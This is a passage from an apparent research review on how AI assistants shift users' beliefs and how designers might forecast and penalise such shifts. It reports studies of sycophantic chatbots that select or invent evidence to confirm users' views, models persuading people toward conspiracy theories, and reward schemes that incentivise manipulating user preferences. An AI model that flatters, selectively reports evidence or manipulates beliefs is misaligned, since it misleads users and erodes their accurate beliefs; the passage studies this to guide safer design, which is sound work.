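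Pohl and colleagues also tested the effect of wording directly, by showing half the participants each topic stated one way and half the opposite statement. For basic income, the wording made little difference to how people changed. Support fell by 0.43 points in one group and 0.36 in the other. Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the lowest overall error, predicted falls of 0.54 and 0.05, so the wording affected its predictions much more than it affected people. Claude Opus 4.6's predictions showed a similar but weaker effect on this topic.

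The models' accuracy depended on knowing the real starting stance. When they had to guess it from the profile, all six got the spread of opinions wrong, and then the final stances too. Leaving out demographics and personality made no consistent difference. The need for an accurate starting stance matters for any forecast more than one step long, because each predicted belief becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting build-up of error *simulation drift*. Carroll and colleagues also forecast step by step, but with a network trained on data from the users it has to predict.

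*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 12 open-weight models. The 341 people in its data rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Each did this three times, giving 1,023 cases. The models played these people from their demographics and personality. The best correlation between a model's starting ratings and the real ones was 0.31, and the predicted changes were only weakly related to the real changes.

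The models also conformed more than people did. Among people, the gap between their own ratings and others' had a correlation of 0.32 with how far they then moved. The correlation was higher in 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55 in one. Larger models weren't reliably more accurate. Because the models started from their own guesses, we can't tell from this study how accurate they would have been from the right starting point. Both studies suggest asking Hanna what she believes before forecasting anything, and asking again from time to time.

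### Customers who leave and users who object

Participants in those experiments were paid to stay to the end, but real users can lose interest and leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 of the chats, the customer went on to pay. Chen sampled 374 chats, stopped each at up to three points, and had a Claude model write the customer's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

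Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Customers were weighing up a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The simulated customers didn't make purchases that the real ones hadn't, and the simulation was much closer to reality for customers who did eventually pay.

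Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. On a five-step scale of closeness to buying, it had been 0.24 steps too keen on average, and this error fell to almost nothing. But the simulator was still 0.10 steps too keen for customers who didn't buy, and was now 0.19 steps too reluctant for those who did. Chen concludes that the instruction had only moved the error from one group to the other.

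But even a perfect simulator would show some of this gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, then one says "busy" and leaves, while the other asks the price and later pays. The conversation so far is the same for both, so the best the simulator can do is give each answer half the time. Compared with what the parents did, its replies will look too keen for the one who left and too reluctant for the one who paid. The instruction may therefore have helped more than Chen allows.

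Still, the original simulator made customers too interested, especially after a sales pitch. Real customers weighed up a purchase 45% of the time after a pitch, compared with 75% for simulated customers. A sales agent trained on the simulated customers would learn that pitching works much better than it does. A shift penalty calculated from the same simulator would probably overstate the effect of a pitch too, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

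The newest evidence comes from *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), which took real conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and compared the user's next message with simulated ones. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
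|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

(Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, in which the real users' figures were about 21% and 9%.)

GPT-6 Luna objected just as often when the assistant agreed with it. It mostly disputed claims that a language model had judged to be wrong, including the opinions of the users it was simulating. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken opinion, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. Suppose Hanna wrongly thinks that eating spinach has given her plenty of iron, and the assistant agrees. The real Hanna would probably be pleased, but a simulated Hanna might correct them both. A company that tested a sycophantic assistant on simulated users like this would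 conclude that flattery does little harm.

The other models came closer to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, although most objected far too often overall. When Luna was told to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed, its difference rose to 12 percentage points, compared with 10 for real users in the same conversations. Simulators can evidently be improved, but each one needs to be checked against real people on the reaction being studied.

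### When an average is good enough

Designers may not need to predict how individuals will change, because the distance D is an average and researchers can measure the average effects of conversation well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) draws on 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, enough to compare AI systems with several classes of human persuader. Individual errors also tend to cancel out. If a model misses each person by about 20 points at random, its estimate of the average for 1,000 people will be off by about 0.6 points.

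Systematic errors don't cancel, however. The average change in PUPPET, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, was about 3 points. Llama overestimated it by 2.8, so it would have predicted almost twice the true change, and GPT-4o underestimated it by 1.3. Without a profile, DeepSeek came within 0.2. A designer could correct a known bias, but the bias may be different for a new policy. Training a policy against a forecast also favors replies whose effects the forecast underestimates, since the penalty on those replies is too small.

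An average also doesn't show who changed. A reply that moves everyone by 5 points has the same average effect as one that moves one person in ten by 50 points and doesn't move the rest. The second is more worrying, especially because a system that adapts to each user can learn to target the people it can most easily influence.

Companies could avoid forecasting by trying each policy on a small group of volunteers and measuring how their beliefs change. That would work for a few candidate policies shortly before release, but not during training, when the policy changes thousands of times.

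### How agreement can feed on itself

Some effects arise only over many turns, because what Hanna says affects the assistant's reply, which affects what she says next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* studies this feedback with a model of a single belief. Suppose that Hanna's iron is in fact normal, and that she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance she is short of it. One round of conversation has four steps:

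1. Hanna states an opinion. The probability that she says she is short of iron equals her current confidence that she is.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two pieces of evidence. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion Hanna has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
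4. Hanna revises her confidence by the rules of probability. A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

A naive Hanna assumes that a report saying she is short of iron has a probability of 3/5 if she is and 2/5 if she isn't. Each such report therefore multiplies her odds of being short of iron by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and each report pointing the other way divides them by 1.5, so only the net number of reports matters. She starts at odds of 1 to 1. After 11 net reports, her odds are 1.5^11, or about 86 to 1, which is 98.9% confidence. After 12, they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. In the simulation, anyone who reaches 99% confidence in the false belief counts as having undergone a catastrophic delusional spiral.

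An impartial chatbot seldom gets her there, because only 40% of its reports point the wrong way. With a sycophantic one, the share depends on what she already thinks. If p is her confidence that she is short of iron, the chance that the next report supports this is

π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4

With π at 0.8, that chance is 48% when she starts. After three net reports in favour, her confidence is 77% and the chance has risen to 70%. After six, her confidence is 92% and the chance is 82%. The chance reaches 50% when her confidence is about 52.5%, and above that level the reports favour her mistake on average rather than the truth. A few early reports can therefore decide whether she moves towards the truth or her mistake, even though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything.

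The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and significantly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the naive users spiralled, because the chatbot only echoed them and they could become certain of either view. False information alone doesn't explain the result, because a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level of π above zero.

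A ban on false statements would help only partly. Suppose the chatbot must report one of its two real pieces of evidence but can choose which. If Hanna says she is short of iron, the chance that at least one piece agrees with her is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64, versus 0.4 for a piece picked at random. With π at 0.8, the tipping point rises from 52.5% to about 76%, so it takes a longer run of misleading reports to push her past it. In the simulation, truthful but selective chatbots caused fewer spirals than ones that could invent evidence. Even at π = 0.1, though, they caused significantly more than an impartial chatbot.

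Informed users, who suspect the sycophancy and try to estimate π, were safer. But when the chatbot could invent evidence and π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values of π, the sycophancy became so obvious that they learned to ignore it. A chatbot that told only selected truths was more dangerous to informed users than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to spot. It raised the rate of spirals at every level of π from 0.2 upwards.

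Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, also find a tipping point, using a different model. In their model, the user's log-odds change continuously. The user's own scepticism pulls them back, while feedback pushes them outwards with strength a, the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user likes being flattered. If the user has no prior leaning either way, their beliefs settle back near the middle when a is below a threshold set by their scepticism. When a is above that threshold, the middle becomes unstable and the user drifts to one of two firm convictions. Because a is a product, reducing either factor to zero removes the feedback. Strong enough outside evidence can also dislodge a false conviction.

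These results can't predict what will happen to Hanna. Nobody has measured whether one report multiplies her odds by 1.5 or 1.05, and the researchers say they set these values arbitrarily, within a range that seemed plausible. Her belief about iron also depends on her other beliefs, which this model leaves out. A simulator built on a network of connected beliefs could include them. Even if the one-belief model described her perfectly, it would often give only the probability of each outcome. At π = 1, for example, she would be as likely to end up certain that her iron is normal as certain that it's low.

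The model can still show how a harm arises and which remedies would only partly remove it. Its main results don't depend strongly on the exact numbers, so a designer can learn from it that accurate statements aren't enough to prevent the harm if the assistant selects them to match what the user already thinks. A designer can also test for that selection without predicting anyone's beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, each leaning slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the assistant offers conflicting evidence.

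## Deciding which changes count as safe

Suppose a designer could forecast perfectly that a new assistant would raise Hanna's estimate of the chance that she is short of iron from 25% to 40%. To decide whether to penalise this shift, the designer would still need a baseline to compare the 40% with and a measure of the distance between them. The recommender method's choices for both need rethinking for conversation. Its baselines were the user's initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random slates, and its distance was the extra value that a policy's items gained from the shift.

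### What would Hanna have believed otherwise?

A random recommender can serve as a baseline because it still shows people real articles. An assistant that gave random replies would be useless, so Hanna's beliefs after talking to it would not be a meaningful comparison. Designers could instead compare a new assistant with no assistant, an earlier model, a neutral encyclopedia, a human adviser or a discussion among several people.

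Which of two assistants looks safer can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the evidence about Hanna's diet and symptoms supports an estimate of 40%. A careful assistant leaves her at 40%, while a flattering one plays up her hunch that something is wrong and leaves her at 70%. The table uses invented figures to show how far each assistant has shifted her from five possible baselines.

| Baseline | Hanna's estimate under it | Shift with the careful assistant | Shift with the flattering assistant |
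|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 25% | 15 points | 45 points |
| Earlier model, also flattering | 70% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Encyclopedia article | 30% | 10 points | 40 points |
| Doctor | 40% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Discussion group | 55% | 15 points | 15 points |

If the company uses its earlier model as the baseline, the careful assistant looks like the dangerous one.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues use the no-assistant baseline, which counts as influence any departure from how a person would have changed without the system. This baseline penalises teaching as much as misleading, and they point out that influence may be the main reason for building an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. The baseline is also vague, because without the assistant Hanna might have searched the web, asked her sister or forgotten about iron altogether.

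An earlier model is the easiest baseline because the company still has it and can assign users at random to the old and new versions. But using it means accepting whatever effects the old model had on users. If OpenAI had used its sycophantic update of April 2025 as the baseline, a penalty for departing from it would have discouraged fixing the sycophancy. Small changes can also add up. If each release is allowed to move people 3 points relative to the previous one, ten releases could move them 30 points.

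An encyclopedia article gives everyone the same facts, so this baseline allows Hanna to learn them. But it would penalise an assistant for asking what she eats and adjusting its answer, which is much of what makes an assistant useful. Rahman and colleagues used a similar baseline in their study of values, where the control group read a fixed summary of the considerations. No suitable article exists for many personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner.

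Using a human adviser as the baseline would permit the kinds of influence we already accept from each other, including encouragement and blunt disagreement. But Hanna's doctor, her sister and a supplement salesman would leave her with three different estimates, so designers would have to say which adviser they trust. They would also have to pay for a lot of human advice to establish the baseline.

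### Opinion change in a deliberative poll

Researchers have turned only one of these baselines, group discussion, into a published test for language models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its baseline from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts from competing sides and give their views again.

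People who disagree about a proposal can still agree that this is a fair way for opinion on it to change. It also comes closer than random slates to the fully informed user that Carroll and colleagues originally wanted as a baseline for recommenders.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average. The rest chatted about travel, to show how much ratings change without any discussion of the topic. The models had minimal instructions to act as discussion partners.

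Individual ratings moved in either direction by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political proposals and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. An association that strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for the chatbot ones. The travel group showed no such association, so talking about the topic must have mattered. These figures show an association, but they don't establish that the models closely reproduce the effects of deliberation.

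Unlike the conversations with the models, the deliberative polls had clearly brought people closer together. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (a rise of 0.03). The overall spread of opinion (the standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise wasn't clearly different from the travel group's, so the models may have failed to bring people together without driving them further apart. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that an assistant may tell people what they want to hear more often than a neighbour with opposing politics would, but they didn't test this.

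Measuring change as the distance between averages would not detect polarisation. If one person moves from 4 to 3 and another from 6 to 7, the average stays at 5, but the two end up twice as far apart. Designers who care about polarisation therefore have to measure the spread as well.

The six models barely differed in how they changed people's views, although participants rated DeepSeek's model highly and GPT-5 much lower. So a company can't infer how a model influences people from how much they enjoy talking to it. It also couldn't have used this benchmark to choose between the six.

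Deliberative polling has obvious gaps as a general baseline. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect other results to go out of date too. All the data come from the US, and the method reflects Western liberal ideas of good debate. Experts also have to decide what goes into the briefing materials. And nobody will hold a deliberative poll on a question about one person, such as whether Hanna is short of iron.

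An assistant could also inform people better than a poll does, and penalising the difference would then be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues would investigate large differences one by one and worry most about those that benefit the company behind the model. They advise against training models to match the polls. Their benchmark could therefore serve as a check before release, but it isn't meant to supply the baseline for a shift penalty.

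People's opinions can end up matching a poll's result without having changed in the same way. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in deliberation, cites Neblo's argument that the case for deliberation depends on whether opinions change through processes such as giving reasons. An assistant that used flattery to move people to the same opinions would get the same score, but it wouldn't deserve as much trust.

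### Two ways to get the distance wrong

Even with the right baseline, a badly chosen distance can hide a harmful change. The recommender distance is based on how much the user values each item. In conversation, the obvious counterpart is the user's rating of each reply.

Suppose Hanna rates the assistant's replies at 0.8 out of 1. Over a few weeks, she comes to believe that it's impossible to take too much iron, which is false and could hurt her. She still likes clear and friendly replies, so her rating stays at 0.8. The recommender distance is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so a penalty based on it would do nothing.

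The remedy is to measure the belief itself, but a shift penalty based on the distance from users' initial beliefs can discourage an assistant from correcting a mistake as strongly as from causing it. Suppose one user's confidence in a false claim, such as that the Moon landings were staged, falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The absolute difference is 0.8 for both users, and the squared difference is 0.64. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, generally depends on which of the two comes first, but here it is 1.76 in both cases.

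Scoring beliefs against the truth fixes this. The claim is false, so it counts as 0, and the error is the squared distance between the user's confidence and 0. The error falls from 0.81 to 0.01 for the user who gave up the claim and rises from 0.01 to 0.81 for the user who adopted it. The designer can then penalise only increases in error.

Hanna hasn't had her blood test yet, so the truth is still unknown. But the designer can use the expected error. If the evidence supports a probability q that she is short of iron, and her own estimate is p, the expected error is

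q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

With q at 0.4, the expected error is about 0.26 at her original estimate of 25%. It falls to 0.24 if the careful assistant leaves her at 40%, and rises to 0.33 if the flattering one leaves her at 70%. The q(1 − q) term on the right-hand side is the same whatever she believes, so only her distance from q changes the error. Scoring against the truth therefore amounts to choosing what the evidence supports as the baseline. Somebody still has to supply q, which is easier for iron deficiency than for what her sister meant by a text message.

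Values have no q, since no evidence could settle how much Hanna should value no longer feeling tired. An appendix to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues considers judging a system's actions as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This would remove the reward for deceiving someone. But designers would have to separate people's beliefs from their preferences, and people's feedback mixes the two with moods, appetites and biases.

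### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

Experiments on conspiracy theories show how much the direction of a shift in belief matters. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants told GPT-4 Turbo what they believed and why, and the model replied to their evidence with counterarguments. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to their data record, the effect occurred even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

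The model did this almost entirely with true statements. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

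A penalty on departures from initial beliefs would have discouraged all of this. But removing the penalty would also allow a model to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and was then randomly assigned to a model instructed to argue against the theory or for it. The table shows the average change in belief.

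| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

When instructed to raise belief in the theories, a fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

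The two versions of GPT-4o without the accuracy rule raised people's belief in the theories about as much as they lowered it. A fact-checking model classed about 91% of the theories in the GPT-4o experiments as false, so the conversations that lowered belief mostly made people's beliefs more accurate, while those that raised it mostly made them less accurate. A symmetric distance between the average beliefs before and after the conversations would be nearly the same in both cases.

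One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the researchers had the model correct its false claims. The participant's belief was 50 points from its starting value after the false claims, and 39 points from it after the correction. Counting the theory as false, the squared error went from 0.24 to 0.98 and then to 0.01.

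Promotion and debunking also differed in how their effects were spread across participants, which the averages don't show. With the first model in the table, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion tended to make many people slightly more confident in the theory, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs.

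The accuracy rule suggests requiring true statements instead of measuring beliefs. The rule cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as effective. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments. A model can stress suggestive facts and leave out the context, and checking its sentences one by one wouldn't reveal this.

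Scoring beliefs against the truth has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how people arrived at them. When the model without safeguards argued against conspiracy theories, about 12% of its checkable claims were false. A score based only on the final belief would reward the model even if those false claims were what led people to the right conclusion. Designers who object to this need to check both the claims and the resulting belief.

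Ratings are no substitute for either check. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted their theory than when it debunked it. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better overall ratings for debunking, so this may not hold in general.)

Whether a change counts as safe can also depend on whether belief or behaviour is measured. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22. After promotion by Claude or Grok, private belief rose by more than 20 points on its own scale, but the proportion who would support the theory publicly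 rose by only about 9 percentage points, so a distance based on what people say in public would have missed most of the harm.

These conspiracy theories were mostly about old events, for which q is close to 0. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studies theories about events that are still unfolding. For these theories, q may change from day to day, and an assistant that confidently debunks a rumour could turn out to be wrong.

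### Which Bob should decide?

Where no evidence can settle the matter, designers could let the person judge. But someone may judge a change differently before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, has one fixed reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world.

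The main example is Bob, who is not naturally a conspiracy theorist. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or leave him alone. Seeing the content makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and being left alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he values being shown the content at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values being shown the content at 100 and being left alone at −100.

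Suppose the system maximises current reward, so Bob scores each event by the preferences he has at the time. The first exposure scores −100 because he hates it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives every later exposure 100. The table compares these totals with the totals under his original preferences.

| Steps | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him the content every time, by current reward | Showing him the content every time, by initial reward |
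|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores higher on current reward than leaving him alone, from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward is higher after the change, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the change.

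Judging by initial reward protects this Bob, since his initial self always wants the system to leave him alone. But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted. His initial reward then favours showing him the content at every step, for a total of 1,000 over ten steps. If he later lost interest in conspiracies, the system would draw him back in, ignoring his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again what he wants from time to time might not help, because if he were still a conspiracy theorist, he would ask for more of the same.

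The example depends on the numbers chosen. The natural Bob might give the first exposure −1,000 because he hates conspiracy theories so much, and it would then take 13 steps for the influence to be worthwhile, rather than three. But the other Bob could raise his own numbers in reply, and the two could keep escalating. To add up their rewards, designers have to assume that 100 means the same to both, and Carroll and colleagues don't see how anyone could establish that.

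A second example shows that better numbers wouldn't be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she gives 100 to nudges and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give both answers. Designers need to know what the change is, as well as how each version of the person rates it.

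### Eight objectives for three people

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different rule about whose judgement counts. The table shows what a system following each objective would do with Bob, who starts in his natural state; Diana, who starts tired; and Derek, the aspiring poet who would hate a poet's life.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
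| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Shows him conspiracies | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows him conspiracies | Encourages him | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
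| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
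| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

Final reward is the most permissive standard. Even a system that can act only once will show Bob the content, because he will approve once it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people rate replies after reading them. A reply that persuades a rater by flattery or by hiding information also gets a good rating. By this standard, debunking a conspiracy theory and promoting one could both count as successes, if the people persuaded were glad of it afterwards.

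Privileged reward works well if designers choose the right version of the person, but choosing it was the original problem. If they choose wrongly, for example by picking the Derek who longs to write, the system will push him into a life he hates.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that every version of the person must rate the system's policy at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. It can therefore influence people in ways that all their possible selves would welcome. If Hanna would want the assistant to correct her about iron doses, both while she holds the false belief and after she gives it up, it may do so. But a committed conspiracy theorist who didn't want to hear counterarguments could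 veto them, even if they were true and the person would later be grateful.

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harming either Bob or Derek, and they do so by leaving everyone alone, including Diana. Each of the other six either makes a clear mistake with at least one of the two men or depends on which version of the person the designers choose. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a system that does very little or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this choice, since the comparison already assumes complete knowledge of how people change and what each version of them wants. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change, and usually do it acceptably without any theory.

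Their framework also lets Bob rate what the system does, but he can't directly rate the change from one version of himself to another. People care about how they change. Someone may be willing to change their mind because of an argument but not because of flattery, even if they end up with the same belief. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions for such transitions might capture this better.

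### Can beliefs withstand side effects?

A path-specific objective avoids some of these judgements, but it is safe only if the protected part of a person is stable enough that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues guessed that political beliefs might be stable enough.

The conspiracy experiments provide little evidence on this because their models had instructions to change people's minds. They show that beliefs can be deliberately influenced, which is a reason to remove the incentive, but they don't show what happens once it is gone. DeliberationBench is more relevant because its models had no instructions to persuade anyone, yet they still moved opinions on policy in ten minutes. A change of opinion isn't harmful in itself, and on average these opinions moved in much the same direction as opinions do after careful deliberation. That is mildly encouraging for political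 views, at least over one short conversation.

Sycophancy is more worrying. Farquhar and colleagues worry about articles that both interest and radicalise a reader, and in conversation, similarly, the most pleasing reply is often one that confirms what Hanna already believes. An assistant trained only to please her now would have no incentive to change her beliefs, so there would be no such incentive for a path-specific objective to remove. Yet the simulations of delusional spiraling show that such agreement can push a false belief towards certainty. Beliefs are therefore not stable against an assistant that aims to please, though they may be against one that reports evidence impartially.

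Self-conceptions seem even less stable. In the study by Li and colleagues, people's self-ratings moved towards GPT-4o's, though nobody had told the model to cause this. A mistaken self-conception can also survive correction. For example, Hanna's trust in her own impressions gives her a reason to doubt the blood test.

A path-specific objective that protects beliefs can also remove incentives that designers want to keep. Suppose a tutor is rewarded for a pupil's exam result, and the lesson improves that result by changing what the pupil believes about chemistry. If designers protect the pupil's beliefs, the objective calculates the exam result as if the lesson had taught the pupil nothing, so a good lesson gets no more reward than a bad one. Designers would have to protect some beliefs and not others, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it is hard to decide how to separate one part of the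 world from another, and hard to observe psychological states at all.

Some beliefs are probably more stable than others. A blood test will soon check Hanna's estimate of her iron level, so an assistant's accidental influence on that estimate may not last. Her belief that her doctor never listens to her may not get a similar check, and it could affect whether she books the next appointment.

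## Representing the user in written profiles and learned vectors

A preference vector can't represent Hanna's belief that her doctor never listens to her, and a penalty can't protect what the user model leaves out. Researchers have recently tried two richer ways of representing a user. A written profile describes the person in ordinary sentences, which a language model reads before it predicts what the person will say or do. A learned vector is a long list of numbers that a neural network learns from data, and researchers then try to translate parts of it into words.

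To support a shift penalty, a written profile or learned vector would have to let designers measure the distance between two states of the same person and forecast how a reply would move the person from one to the other. It would also help if Hanna could read the profile or vector and correct its mistakes.

### From past answers to a written profile

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) start with a person's ratings, such as whether a comment is toxic or an action immoral. A language model reads some of the ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model reads only this description and predicts how the person rated other items. The researchers trained the second model to make these predictions, but did not train the first, so that its descriptions would stay readable.

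One item was about whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The second model gave "moral" a probability of 92% when it had a profile of someone who believed strongly in individual liberty, and gave "immoral" 94% when it had a profile of someone who ranked the collective good above individual needs.

A profile is useful to the extent that it improves the model's predictions of a person's ratings. The loss on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Suppose the average loss is 0.90 when the model has no information about the person, 0.70 when it has the person's example ratings, and 0.75 when it has only the profile. The examples then reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of the usable information in the examples.

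Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the information in the example ratings on all four large datasets, which covered US political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. In the moral judgments data, each "rater" was a single value, right or duty, which is easier to capture in a short description than a person is. The percentage is also relative to the example ratings, so a profile can keep 70% of their information and still contain little about someone whose examples reveal little.

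Five of the study's six datasets included details such as age and gender, and profiles held more usable information than these details in four of the five. The exception was the opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Giving the model both the profile and these details generally worked best.

Sorensen and colleagues also assigned every rater to one of a few shared profiles. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% of that about political opinions, and eight did roughly as well as giving each person their own profile. Shared profiles lost much more of the information about hate speech and moral judgments. A company could therefore describe some of its users' opinions with one of eight labels, but the label would miss any change that didn't move a person into a different group.

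The profile is still a guess about why someone answers as they do. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, in which case the choice between them may be arbitrary. A penalty could then respond to a change in the guess even though the person hasn't changed. They also split each person's ratings at random rather than by date, so the study can't show whether profiles track changes in a person's values.

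### Updating the profile as people talk

Two systems from 2026 update their description of the user after every message. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which models a client in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The system tracks only which of three stages the client is in: not yet accepting that there is a problem, thinking about it, or preparing to act.

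Two parts of the system correspond closely to parts of the recommender method. The transition model, like the dynamics model, gives the probability of each next stage after a counselling move, such as asking an open question or giving information. The observation model corresponds to the choice model and gives the probability that someone at a given stage would say a particular thing.

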